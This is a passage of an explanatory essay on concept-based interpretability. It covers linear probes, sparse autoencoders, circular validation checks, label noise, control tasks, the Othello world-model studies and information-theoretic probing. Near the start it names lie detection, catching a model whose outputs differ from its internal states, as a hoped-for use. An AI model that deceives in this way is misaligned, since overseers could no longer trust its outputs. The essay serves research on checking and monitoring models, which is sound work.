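# Checking an AI system's learned concepts against human-defined facts, and when the check is circular

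## What is compared, and what makes a check circular

Researchers in concept-based interpretability look inside a trained neural network for internal states that correspond to ideas people use, such as "true", "toxic" or "this square of the board is occupied". They test each correspondence by comparing the internal state with facts that people have recorded, measured or judged. One hoped-for use is lie detection, which means catching a model whose output differs from what its internal states indicate. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) discusses this use at length. A lie detector of this kind is only as reliable as the comparison it is based on, and some comparisons are circular, meaning that they would have come out positive whatever was inside the network.

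The example throughout is a language model and the concept "capital city". A language model is a network trained to predict the next piece of a text.

### Activations, directions and probes

A neural network consists of simple units stacked in layers. Each unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes the result through a fixed function. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the network's errors. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (Freiesleben, 2023) gives a short primer. When a network processes the sentence "She flew to Nairobi", it computes a list of numbers, often several thousand, for the word "Nairobi" at every layer. This list is called the activation at that layer.

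An activation is a list of numbers, so it can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per number. A direction is a line in that space, and the point's position along the line gives a score. For an activation h and a direction w, the score is w·h + b, where w·h is the sum of each number in h times the matching number in w, and b is a constant.

The values of w and b come from a probe, a small model, usually linear, that predicts a human-defined label from activations. The recipe in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) starts with a labelling function, a rule that assigns each input a value of the concept. Here the rule assigns 1 to national capitals and 0 to other cities. The researcher runs a few thousand sentences through the model, stores the activations, and fits w and b so that capitals tend to score high. Then she scores cities she did not use in the fitting.

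The usual measure of the result is the AUROC, the chance that a random positive case scores above a random negative one. In an invented example, the new capitals score 2.1 (Paris), 1.5 (Nairobi) and 0.4 (Canberra), and the other cities score 0.9 (Sydney), −0.8 (Lyon) and −1.2 (Mombasa). These make nine pairs of a capital with a non-capital, and the capital scores higher in all but one, Canberra with Sydney. The AUROC is therefore 8/9, or about 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It measures only ranking. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, found that probes with practically equal AUROCs can track different mixtures of things, depending on their training data.

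A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained without labels to rewrite each activation as a few active features out of many. One feature might be active on Paris, Nairobi and Canberra and almost nowhere else. A person or another model then looks over that list and labels the feature "capital city". *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025) adds another family of methods, which start from the model's outputs. These methods score the model's answers for the concept, then search for the internal change that raises the score.

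### The four parts of a check

Any check of this sort needs four things. The first is a claim about the system, for instance that the model has a direction for "capital city" at layer 15. The second is a standard of fact that settles the right label, such as an official list of capitals. The third is a method of reading the internal state, such as a probe or an autoencoder feature. The fourth is a rule for when agreement counts as finding the concept, such as an AUROC above 0.9 on unseen cities.

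The claim pairs an internal state, such as a direction or a neuron, with what that state represents, such as being a capital. Williams and colleagues use philosophers' terms for these, calling the state the vehicle and what it represents the content. Interpretability researchers use "feature" for both, which is unfortunate because a check is supposed to establish that the vehicle has that content.

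The verdict rule tends to get the least attention, but it can determine the result. Network dissection, which David Bau and colleagues introduced in 2017, matches units of an image classifier with concepts. It compares the image region where a unit is most active with the region that annotators marked as, say, "wheel", by dividing the area they share by the total area they cover. A perfect match scores 1. Freiesleben points out that Bau's team counted any unit scoring at least 0.04 as a concept detector, and that the best units shown reached only about 0.30. None of those units would have passed a threshold of 0.5.

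### Recovered, represented, used

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) lists mismatches between measurements and claims among the field's recurring errors. Its example is a paper that shows that a concept is linearly decodable but reports that the network computes it.

The weakest claim is that someone can recover the information from the activations. Tree rings carry information about a tree's age, as *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) observes, but nobody supposes that the tree represents its age to itself. A sufficiently powerful decoder can recover almost anything, because it can supply missing facts itself. For example, if an activation preserves only the spelling of "Nairobi", a decoder that already stores a list of capitals can still output "capital". *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) makes a comparison with an encrypted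 file, whose original contents are available only to someone with the key. Restricting the decoder to a linear probe limits how much it can compute, so a successful probe gives some evidence that the information is in a form that later layers could use.

A stronger claim is that the system represents the concept, meaning that some internal state stands for being a capital. Such a state can also misrepresent a city. Sydney's score of 0.9 may mean that the model mistakenly represents Sydney as a capital, or that the direction correctly represents it as a "capital or world-famous city". Correlation alone doesn't show which is true. Baker and colleagues make the same point about a brain area that responds both to faces and to electrical outlets that look like faces. The area is either misrepresenting the outlets or correctly representing a broader class, and calling the response an error requires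 an assumption about what the response is for.

The strongest claim is that the system uses the concept, meaning that the internal state affects what the model does. Information can be relevant and easy to decode without being used. To test for use, a researcher shifts the model's activation for Sydney along the concept's direction during a run and checks whether the model then continues the text as though Sydney were a seat of government.

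Writers disagree about where "represents" belongs on this scale. *Representation in large language models* (2025) sets out the philosopher Harding's 2023 criteria, which require all of it: the activations bear information about the property, the system uses that information for its task, and the state could in principle misrepresent. Freiesleben likewise requires that a part of the model be active on instances of the concept, and that removing or altering that part remove or change the concept's role in the prediction. *Representation in large language models* itself drops the misrepresentation condition, on the grounds that a mostly inaccurate state can still support success in a narrow domain. But *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) describes a small network in which a state that wrongly marks two inputs as the same helps to explain a wrong answer, and explanations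 of that kind are worth keeping. Part of this disagreement is about how to use the word "represents". It is easier to sort the evidence. A linear probe's score on unseen cases supports the claim that the property can be recovered in a convenient format, and any stronger claim needs another experiment.

A model that uses the concept "capital city" may still lack particular facts about capitals. Williams and colleagues distinguish representing a property from representing a whole proposition, such as that Paris is the capital of France. They consider it an open question whether and how models build representations of propositions from representations of properties.

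### A test for circularity

A check is circular if it would have returned the same positive verdict had the system lacked the concept. Let p be the probability of a positive verdict if the system has the concept, and q the probability if it does not. A positive verdict multiplies the odds that the system has the concept by p/q. If p = 0.95 and q = 0.10, even odds become 9.5 to 1. If p and q are both 0.95, the odds don't change, so the system may still have the concept, but the positive verdict is no evidence that it does.

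Sometimes researchers can measure q directly. In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found "active" brain regions using a standard analysis. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* runs a similar test on BERT, an early language model, with random weights in place of trained ones. It feeds 300 sentences from film reviews through the network and trains a probe to tell positive sentences from negative ones. The probe does better than chance, even though an untrained network has no concept of sentiment. This is probably because random weights scramble the words without erasing them, so the probe can learn which scrambled patterns go with praise.

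Accepting any result that is better than chance is circular in this setting. A better rule requires the trained network to outperform a randomised version of itself under the same procedure. When *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies such a rule to probing, some findings disappear and others shrink substantially.

The phrase "had the system lacked the concept" does not specify what the system would have been like instead. The crudest alternative is a random network. A more troublesome one is a model that has learned which cities are famous but nothing about capitals, since it would also rank Paris above Lyon and Nairobi above Mombasa. A check on those four cities could therefore be sound against the random network but circular against the fame-tracking model. Testing Canberra against Sydney, Ottawa against Toronto and Ankara against Istanbul would be much better, because the capital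 in each pair is the less famous city.

### Human words in the question

Every check might seem circular because people supply the concept, and philosophers have raised a version of this worry. Bau's team reported that a network trained to recognise scenes such as airfields and hangars had also learned the concept "airplane". Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, replies that this claim depends on human interpretation. The method shows that a unit is active on certain image regions. People call those regions airplanes, but the unit might equally be responding to shiny tubes with horizontal bars.

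Räz's argument rests on an old distinction between a concept's extension, the things it applies to, and its meaning. Researchers specify a concept with examples, which are only part of its extension, and many meanings can fit the same examples. Freiesleben describes a set of basketball pictures in which the basketballs are the only orange objects. A direction found from these pictures may stand for "orange" rather than "basketball". Similarly, the capital is also the seat of government in most countries, so a list of capitals is nearly a list of seats of government. In the Netherlands, the capital is Amsterdam but the government is in The Hague. Researchers can't tell from a test set without such exceptions whether a direction tracks capitals or seats of government.

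Some methods generate a synthetic image that activates a unit as strongly as possible, and people then say what the image shows. The images are strange and ambiguous, and Freiesleben also worries that people who look for human concepts in them tend to find some.

This is a serious argument about how much a check can establish, but it does not make all checks circular. Testing a model for the concept "capital city" requires already having the concept, just as testing water for lead requires knowing what lead is. Either test can still come back negative. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) cites evidence that humans and machines do not necessarily share concepts, and negative results do occur. By Freiesleben's account, only about a quarter of the concepts on the list matched any unit in the network that Bau's team rated most interpretable, even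 with the lenient threshold of 0.04.

Using a human vocabulary is a problem when the procedure cannot answer "none of these". Räz cites Bas van Fraassen's "bad lot" argument, that the best hypothesis on a list may still be a bad one. A procedure that names every unit after its closest match on a fixed list of human concepts will always produce human concepts, and *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) warns against projecting human concepts onto "alien" structure in this way. As modest remedies, Räz suggests using several methods that fail in different ways and trying them on synthetic data in which the intermediate concepts are also labelled.

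### Four ways the answer gets in

The question can be innocent and the procedure still supply its own answer. It happens in four main ways.

- Training labels put the concept into the probe, which can learn the list of capitals for itself from activations that merely tell one name from another (researchers look for this with control tasks, which rerun the procedure on meaningless labels).
- The same facts both select and test the reading, as when a researcher compares thousands of features with one list of capitals, keeps the best match and reports its score on that very list.
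- The judge shares its source with the system judged, as when one language model decides whether another's feature deserves the name "capital city" and both have learned from much the same text.
- The rule for assigning beliefs assumes agreement with people, so that an interpreter who follows a crude principle of charity, and accepts as the model's beliefs only states that match accepted facts, is bound to find its beliefs true.

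Selecting and testing on the same data greatly inflated correlations between brain activity and behaviour in neuroscience long before it became a problem in AI research. The solution is to select on one set of cases and report results on another. Klein does this when comparing ways of choosing a probe, and labels results as merely descriptive when the test cases were also used to pick the best probe.

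Shared sources are harder to remove. Klein's experiments used two language models to judge whether edits to a text had changed one attribute and left the target concept alone. One judge belonged to the same family as one of the models under study. The other did not, which helps, and Klein also compared the verdicts with human labels for the one dataset that had them. But agreement between the two judges was only poor to moderate, so it is hard to say how much the second one protected against circularity.

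## Choosing the facts to check against

Klein's experiments used the judgments of two language models as the standard for checking edits, and those judgments often differed. For some concepts, a short program can label every case correctly. Most concepts fall between these extremes. The difference matters for circularity because a standard may contain the same mistakes as the system being tested, in which case the check counts them as successes.

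### Five kinds of standard

| Standard | Example | Who settles a dispute | How errors arise | Would the fact hold if every labeller were wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computed | the state of a game board, the value of a program variable | anyone who reruns the program | bugs, a badly chosen variable | yes |
| Measured | a city's longitude | a new measurement | faulty instruments, copying mistakes, two places with one name | yes |
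| Recorded or institutional | a capital, an office-holder, a year of death | the institution or its archive | out-of-date or conflicting records | yes for a past event, only partly for an official status |
| Human judgement | whether a review is positive or a comment toxic | a vote, a written guideline, a wider public | carelessness, vague instructions, unrepresentative labellers | depends on how the researcher defines the concept |
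| Written by a model | whether a sentence expresses ambition | people who label a sample by hand | the model's habits, the wording of the prompt | same as for the human concept the model is imitating |

The last column needs some explanation. Nairobi's longitude doesn't depend on what anyone thinks it is. Its status as a capital depends on what Kenya's institutions do, so a list can be wrong about it, but it isn't possible for everyone in the country, including the government, to be wrong. Official statuses also change. Kazakhstan moved its capital from Almaty to Astana in 1997, so a network trained only on older text would probably score Almaty high. This would look like an error when checked against today's list, even if the network had learned the concept "capital city" perfectly. Records of past events are more like measurements. Blanche of Castile died in a particular year, even if every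 chronicle gives the wrong one.

Human judgements are harder to classify. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) propose criteria for when a network contains a model of the world, and they accept human labellers as the standard where a term such as "socially toxic" is hard to define formally. Their worked example is a neuron that Alec Radford and colleagues found in 2017, in a network trained to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. The neuron's activation tracked whether a review was positive. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg treat the neuron as a model of the reviewer's state of mind, with a labeller's quick reading of the review as the standard.

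The reviewer's state of mind and the labeller's reading can differ, since a sarcastic review might fool every labeller. If the concept is what the reviewer felt, all the labellers can be wrong. If the concept is how the review strikes most readers, they can't all be wrong, as long as they resemble most readers. Toxicity is usually a concept of this second sort. A researcher should choose between the two definitions before she collects labels, because otherwise she can pick whichever one fits the probe. (Labels for what a model itself believes are a separate problem, since no reader of its output can simply look them up.)

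### Othello

Othello is a two-player board game played on an eight-by-eight grid. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A disc that Black placed on move 5 may be white by move 9 and black again by move 20.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model on 20 million games of random legal moves. The model saw each game only as a list of squares, such as E3, with no rules, board or colours. After training, its top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained copy. Memorised games can't explain this, because another copy trained without any of the games that begin with C5, one of the four possible first moves, still had an error rate of only 0.02%.

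The team then tested whether the model represents the board. A program that replays the moves gives the true state of every square, so checking against it requires no human judgement. Linear probes that classified squares as black, white or empty did badly, with error rates of 20.4% to 23.1% depending on the layer, compared with 26.7% to 28.9% on an untrained network. Nonlinear probes, which are small neural networks, had an error rate as low as 1.7% on the trained network, but never below 25.4% on the untrained one. Li and colleagues concluded that the model represents the board, but not in a simple linear form.

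That conclusion depended on describing the board by colour. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, kept the same network and changed the labels. They called a disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. A linear probe for mine, yours and empty had an error rate of 0.4% at the best layer, compared with 25% for their linear probe with the old colour labels.

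Simple algebra shows why the labels matter so much. Let m be +1 for a disc that is "mine" and −1 for one that is "yours", and let t be +1 on Black's turn and −1 on White's. The disc's colour is the product m × t, where +1 means black. A linear probe can only compute a weighted sum of m and t, and no such sum has the right sign in all four combinations. A nonlinear probe can compute the product, so the low error of the nonlinear colour probes was compatible with a network that stores ownership and a probe that converts it to colour.

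The Othello study is a good example of a check that corrected a human description without being circular. Linear probes failed when the squares were labelled black or white, the obvious way for a person to describe the board. The program that computed those labels also tracks whose turn it is, so Nanda and colleagues could relabel each piece as belonging to the current player or the opponent without consulting the network. They then tested the new probes on 1,000 games that had not been used to fit them. The new description could also have failed, and on an untrained network their linear probe was right at most 37% of the time.

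It isn't plausible that a second attempt at a description would reach 99.6% accuracy on unseen games by luck, though luck would be a real worry if the researchers had tried thousands. Other evidence doesn't depend on how well the probe fits. Some of the network's attention heads, the components that pass information between positions in the sequence, attend only to every other move, which separates one player's moves from the other's. When Nanda and colleagues pushed activations along the directions they had found, to change the owner of one disc, the predicted moves had an average of 0.10 errors when checked against the altered board, compared with 2.72 without the push.

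The linear colour probe's 75% accuracy gives no reason to think that it picked up any flips. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, computed how well one can predict the board from a record of who placed each disc and when, ignoring every flip. This baseline scored 80%, while the linear colour probe scored 74% in the same test. When squares are labelled mine, yours or empty, the baseline scored 81% and the linear probe 99%, which closes about 92% of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score.

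*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports the same player-relative encoding in separately trained networks, including one with a single layer. In another re-test, *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello and report up to 99% accuracy in recovering the board with an unsupervised method.

Computed standards can still contain mistakes. Nanda and colleagues define "mine" as black on odd-numbered moves and white on even ones. But a player with no legal move has to pass, and the sequence of moves doesn't record passes. After a pass, the rule gives the wrong owner for every disc until the next pass. Anyone who notices the mistake can fix the program, which is the main advantage of this kind of standard.

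### Coordinates and dates

Outside games, researchers can rarely compute the facts they need, but they can often look up a measurement. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) ran about 89,000 place names and a combined 97,000 names of people, titles of works and news headlines through Meta's Llama-2 language models. They fitted linear probes to predict latitude and longitude for the places, year of death for the people, and date of release or publication for the rest. They scored the probes by R², the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions account for. An R² of 1 is perfect, and always guessing the average gives 0.

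The table shows their results on unseen names for the smallest and largest models. The last column is a baseline from Garg, who predicted the same values from the spelling of the names, without a language model.

| Names | Llama-2, 7 billion parameters | Llama-2, 70 billion parameters | Spelling alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places in the world | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Places in the United States | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.46 |
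| Places in New York City | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| Historical figures | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.60 |
| Songs, films and books | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.16 |
| News headlines | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.45 |

A name's spelling is a surprisingly good predictor because it hints at language, region and period. The probes still do much better than spelling for the world and the United States, but not for New York, so their New York scores are not evidence of a map of the city.

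Even the good scores don't show how much geography the model itself has learned. Gurnee and Tegmark note that a model might store only which country a place is in, while the probe learns from its labels where each country lies. To test this, they left out one country at a time when fitting the probe. For each place, they measured the share of places whose predicted positions were closer to its true position than its own prediction was. Chance is 0.5, and lower is better. For the largest model, this error rose from 0.071 to 0.164 when the place's country was left out. The probes tended to put the missing country in the right direction from the others but in the wrong spot. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model has learned spatial features and that the probe memorises how to convert them into latitude and longitude.

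Even when a fact doesn't depend on what people write, such as a city's location, the label may come from text the model was trained on. Gurnee and Tegmark took their world coordinates from DBpedia, a database extracted from Wikipedia, and kept only places whose articles had at least 5,000 views over three years. Llama-2 was very probably trained on many of the same articles. If an article put a village on the wrong side of a border, the model and the label could share the mistake, and the check would count it as a success. Any errors also carry over when the datasets are reused, as in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026), which takes its place names and release dates from them.

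Li, Viégas and Wattenberg note that simple counts of which words occur near each other in text already contain a rough linear model of where places are. By their criteria, a network has "learned" a world model only if no equally simple function could extract that model from the input. They say that showing this for Llama-2's geography would take more work.

A model can learn about the world from text, much as most people learn where Nairobi is from maps and books. But for well-documented places the text and the world agree, so a test on those places can't show which of them the model tracks. A test is more informative where the two differ. For example, Reno is further west than San Diego, though many people guess the opposite because Nevada is east of California. A model that had absorbed this common impression would get the pair wrong. A correct answer still wouldn't show that the model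 had worked out where the cities are, because it could have absorbed a table of coordinates.

Using facts from after the training data ends is a more thorough remedy, because the model can't have copied them. Gurnee and Tegmark's datasets don't provide this test, since their dated items all come from 2020 or earlier and Meta released Llama-2 in 2023. Adding newer items wouldn't be enough. The model can't have learned the release date of a song that came out after training ended, so a wrong reading wouldn't show that it lacks a concept of time.

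A fact that dates from after training has to be one the model could work out. A researcher might give it a description of a new railway station that names the neighbouring towns but no coordinates, then compare the probe's reading with a survey. A model that had only memorised a position for each familiar name would have nothing to retrieve. The probe might still come close by averaging the positions of the towns mentioned, so the test should include pairs that share almost all their words, such as "thirty kilometres north of Nakuru" and "thirty kilometres south of Nakuru". The researcher also needs to know when training ended, including any later updates to the model. Success would show that the model can place something new on its map using text that did not already contain the answer.

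### Human taxonomies

Some standards record how experts have agreed to divide up a subject. *Abstraction Alignment* (Boggust, Bang and colleagues, 2024; presented at CHI 2025) compares a model's confusions with taxonomies of this kind, using the model's outputs as a proxy for its internal states.

An image classifier assigns a probability to each of its classes. The method arranges these classes in a human-made tree of categories and gives each category the sum of the probabilities of the classes below it. It then measures how much of the model's uncertainty disappears one level up the tree. It measures uncertainty as entropy, −Σ p log p, which is zero when all the probability is on one option and grows as the probability spreads out.

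Suppose a classifier gives three classes probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, for an entropy of 1.37 bits. If the classes are all kinds of tree, the category "tree" gets a probability of 1 and no uncertainty remains at that level, so the confusion fits the human taxonomy. If they are an elephant, a mushroom and a chair, all 1.37 bits remain at the higher level, and the confusion doesn't fit.

One of their cases falls between these. The model split its probability between shark, whale and dolphin. The taxonomy that comes with the images groups sharks with fish, and whales and dolphins with aquatic mammals. If shark had the 0.6, then "fish" gets 0.6 and "aquatic mammals" 0.4, and the entropy falls only to 0.97 bits. By this standard, most of the confusion counts as a mismatch with the human categories, even though "large sea animals" is also a human category and the photographs are so small that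 gills and blowholes barely show. Over the whole test set, most of the model's mistakes did not fit the biological and practical groupings, and Boggust and colleagues found that the model tended to group images by visual properties such as colour.

The standard itself was sometimes flawed. In another study, they asked four medical experts to examine MIMIC-III, a collection of hospital records in which people assigned diagnostic codes to clinical notes. The experts found that the codes didn't always follow the World Health Organization's classification of diseases. Some of the mismatches came from known problems in the classification, some of which the WHO has recently addressed.

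So a mismatch can be a reason to revise the taxonomy, but revising it can also make the check circular. If a researcher groups sharks with whales because the model confuses them, then reports that the model fits the new taxonomy, she has guaranteed the result. Changing the description in Othello was safe because the program's labels stayed fixed and the new probes were tested on new games. No program supplies the labels for a revised taxonomy, so it needs new data and a justification that doesn't rely on the model, for example that doctors treat two conditions in the same way.

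### When some of the labels are wrong

Records, judgements and taxonomies all contain errors, which change what an agreement score means. Suppose annotators label 1,000 cities as capitals or not, and get a random 100 of them wrong. If the model classifies every city correctly, a perfect reading of it will differ from those 100 labels and score 90%.

Now take a reading that is right 90% of the time and whose errors have nothing to do with the annotators'. It agrees with a label when both are right or when both are wrong. With a for the reading's accuracy and e for the label error rate, the expected agreement is

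a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

So a score of 82% here means an accuracy of 90%. If e is known, the researcher can calculate the accuracy from the agreement: a = (agreement − e)/(1 − 2e).

The calculation fails when the reading and the annotators share the same errors. A reading that shares all of the annotators' errors scores 100%, ten points more than a reading that is always right. A reading scores 95% if it shares half of their errors and has no others. This is a serious problem for language models, whose training text may contain the same misconceptions. If annotators tend to mark Sydney as a capital because it is famous, a direction that tracks fame will score higher than one that tracks capitals.

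Reviewing only the cases where the reading and the labels disagree can also be circular, because it misses the errors they share. For the reading with 82% agreement, this review covers about 180 cities. The label was wrong in 90 of them, and correcting those labels raises the score to 91%, slightly above the true accuracy because the reading and the label are both wrong on 10 other cities. The reading that copied every label error has no disagreements to review, so its score stays at 100%. An audit therefore has to include a random sample of the cases where the reading and the labels agree.

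### Labels written by another model

Language models can now write and label examples in bulk, which makes them an attractive source of standards for concepts with no official list. In *What are They Thinking?*, Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) used one to build datasets for ambition, investigation, democracy and envy. Using passages from old books as templates, OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote two new passages for each template, one with the concept and one without. GPT-4o then relabelled all the passages under a different prompt, and the team kept only pairs whose passages received opposite labels. This left between 8,296 and 15,350 examples for each concept.

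People were involved at one step, when the team refined the labelling prompt until the labels it produced matched student annotators' hand labels on more than 90% of at least 360 examples. If the team used the same examples to refine the prompt and to calculate the final agreement rate, that rate is probably a little high. The team also acknowledges that some examples were quite subjective and that the amount of label error is unknown.

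The best linear probe for ambition in Llama-3-8B, a later model from Meta, agreed with GPT-4o's labels 92% of the time. If a random tenth of those labels were wrong, a perfect probe would agree with only 90% of them. The filter may have removed most of the bad labels, or the probe may have learned some of GPT-4o's labeling habits, and we can't tell which from the score alone. To see how the filter couldَ have this effect, suppose the two passages in each pair really do differ and GPT-4o mislabels each passage independently 10% of the time. Then 81% of pairs get two right labels and 1% get two wrong ones. The filter keeps only these pairs, so about 99% of the remaining labels are right.

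Some of the published examples suggest that the pairs don't always differ as they should. In one pair for democracy, the passage labelled as having the concept includes "Residents have every right to be heard", while the one labelled as lacking it includes "The residents have every right to express concern". It is hard to see what principle separates them.

To check that the probes weren't simply learning arbitrary labels, the team randomised the labels, and accuracy fell to about 50%. This shows that the original labels follow some real pattern in the text, but the pattern might be specific to how GPT-4o writes when asked for ambition. A probe that used only word choice, by averaging the word vectors before the model had processed any context, was 87% accurate for ambition. Abdelwahab and colleagues acknowledge that one model with one prompt wrote all the examples, including those in the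 test set, so accuracy on the test set may not carry over to other text.

Garg found a starker case in a set of 2024 probes that read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of a Llama-2 chat model. Language models had written the conversations by role-playing users with assigned attributes, so each label records what a model was told to portray, not a real user's attribute. A simple classifier that counted words and letter sequences in the conversations was right 92% to 98% of the time, and the published probes scored 94% to 98%. Since the conversations were written to reveal the attributes, these scores can't show whether the chat model represents them.

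The test is fairer when the training and test conversations come from different models. For socioeconomic status, the word-counting classifier was 97% accurate when it was trained and tested on conversations from the same model. Its accuracy fell to 90% when it was trained on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested on Llama-2's, which suggests that part of its success came from patterns specific to the first model's writing. Two models may still share some patterns, so passages written and labelled by people make a better final test, even if there are only a few hundred of them.

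## Ruling out that the probe supplied the concept

A check can be unsound even when its labels are accurate. A probe is a trained model too, so it can learn the concept from the labels even if the network never did. The concept may also be detectable in the raw input, before the network has processed it. And a researcher who tries enough layers will probably find one that scores well by luck.

### Training and testing a linear probe

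To train a linear probe for "capital city", a researcher first splits the cities whose activations she has stored into training, validation and test sets. From here on, the model's weights stay fixed and only the probe changes.

The probe starts with arbitrary values of w and b. For each training example, it turns the score s = w·h + b into a probability, 1/(1 + e^−s), so a score of 0 becomes 50% and Paris's score of 2.1 becomes 89%. The loss for the example is −log of the probability the probe gave to the right label, which is close to zero for a confident correct answer and large for a confident wrong one. The training algorithm calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the average loss, adjusts the weights slightly to lower it, and repeats. The researcher stops training when it no longer improves results on the validation set, and only then scores the test set.

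Accuracy on the training set means very little. If an activation has 4,096 numbers, a linear probe has 4,097 adjustable values and can almost always fit any labels on up to 4,097 examples. It could reach 100% on 2,000 cities labelled by coin flips, but it would then score about 50% on new cities, which is why the test set matters.

A test set is much weaker evidence if it shares words with the training set. Suppose the researcher splits the data by sentence rather than by city, so that "She flew to Nairobi" is in the training set and "Nairobi was hot" is in the test set. The probe can then score well by storing one fact per city and looking it up.

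### Random labels as a control

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, found a way to measure how much a probe can do by memorising words. They trained probes on ELMo, a 2018 language model, to assign each word in a sentence one of 45 part-of-speech tags, such as singular noun or adverb. Then they repeated the procedure with meaningless tags, choosing one at random for each distinct word and using it wherever that word occurred, so "dog" might be tagged as an adverb in every sentence.

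A control task trains a probe to predict tags assigned to words at random. These tags follow no grammatical rule, so a probe can only learn them one word at a time. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
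| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The largest probe scored 97.3% on the real tags, a tenth of a point above the linear probe, but it also came within five points of that score on random tags unrelated to grammar. Its score on the real tags is therefore poor evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. Low selectivity shows that the probe could have memorised the real tags, not that it did. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units removed much of the probe's ability to learn random tags and barely reduced its accuracy on the real ones. Dropout, a common precaution that randomly switches off parts of the probe during training, didn't reliably help. Even the linear probe learned 71.2% of the random tags, so a simple probe still needs a control.

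The control has to contain a pattern that the probe could learn. If the researcher tests her capital-city probe only on new cities, learning the random labels of the training cities can't help it predict those of the test cities. Control accuracy will be about 50% for any probe, so selectivity adds no information to the accuracy she already had. The randomised labels that Abdelwahab and colleagues used have the same problem, since each passage had its own random label.

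*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts control tasks to newer language models. Its probes predict whether an internal state from a model's step-by-step reasoning will correct a wrong answer when researchers copy it into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting only a state's position. One control therefore gives every state at a position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 real probes had a higher AUROC than the shuffled control, by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

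Hewitt and Liang's own results suggest that high selectivity doesn't always indicate that a representation genuinely encodes the property, although *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, says it does. They also probed a version of ELMo with trained word vectors but untrained layers above them. The linear probe scored 96.3% on this version, with a selectivity of 20.6. Most of the 26.0 in the table was therefore available without training the layers that process context.

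The control score depends on the network as well as the probe. Subtracting selectivity from accuracy shows that the same linear probe scores 75.7% on random tags with the untrained layers, 71.2% with ELMo's first layer and 65.2% with its second. The word's identity becomes harder to decode from each successive layer in that list.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) ran into this problem with a method that gets tags by prompting the model. The method scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. That gap made it the least selective method in the comparison, though another experiment in the paper pointed the opposite way. The paper questions the assumption that activations can't contain information about random labels. If each word has a fixed label, that label is a fact about the word, and activations carry information about words.

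### The information was already in the input

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object to probing on more basic grounds. They argue that a probe should estimate mutual information, which is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For a label T and an activation R, it is

I(T;R) = H(T) − H(T|R),

where H(T) is the entropy of the label and H(T|R) is the entropy that remains for someone who knows R. If half the cities are capitals, H(T) is 1 bit, and activations that settle the question every time carry 1 bit of information about it.

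The activations contain as much information about the label as the sentence S that produced them, so I(T;R) equals I(T;S). The network computes the activations from the sentence, and processing can lose information about the label but can't add any, so I(T;R) is at most I(T;S). No information is lost either, because two different sentences almost never produce exactly the same activations, and someone with unlimited computing power could therefore recover the sentence from them.

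This argument doesn't depend on what the network has learned, so it also applies to nearly any network with random weights. An unlimited probe would find "capital city" in both the trained network and the random one, so a positive result would be no evidence that the trained network had learned the concept. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that we would learn about language from perfect probes, not about the network.

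They also reject the distinction between "the representation encodes the property" and "the probe learned the task". They argue that the two are the same if the aim is to estimate information, and that the most accurate probe is always the best one because a weaker probe underestimates the information present. They also object that the best possible solution to a control task is a lookup table, so choosing probes for selectivity favours probes that are bad at memorising, even though knowing a language involves a lot of memorising.

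Their alternative is to measure how much more information the activations provide than a simple baseline. They compared a multilingual version of BERT with fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector regardless of its sentence. In English, the part-of-speech tags had an entropy of 3.61 bits, which fastText reduced to 0.39 and BERT to 0.23. BERT beat fastText on this task in only five of eleven languages. BERT did better in every language on grammatical relations such as subject and object, which depend more on context, but its largest gain over fastText, in English, was only 12% of the original entropy.

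For Turkish parts of speech, BERT's activations came out 0.13 bits worse than fastText. The activations can't actually contain less information, because they determine the word, and the word determines its fastText vector. The negative result comes from training a real probe on limited data, so even these experiments were partly measuring how easy the information is to extract.

### Measuring ease of extraction

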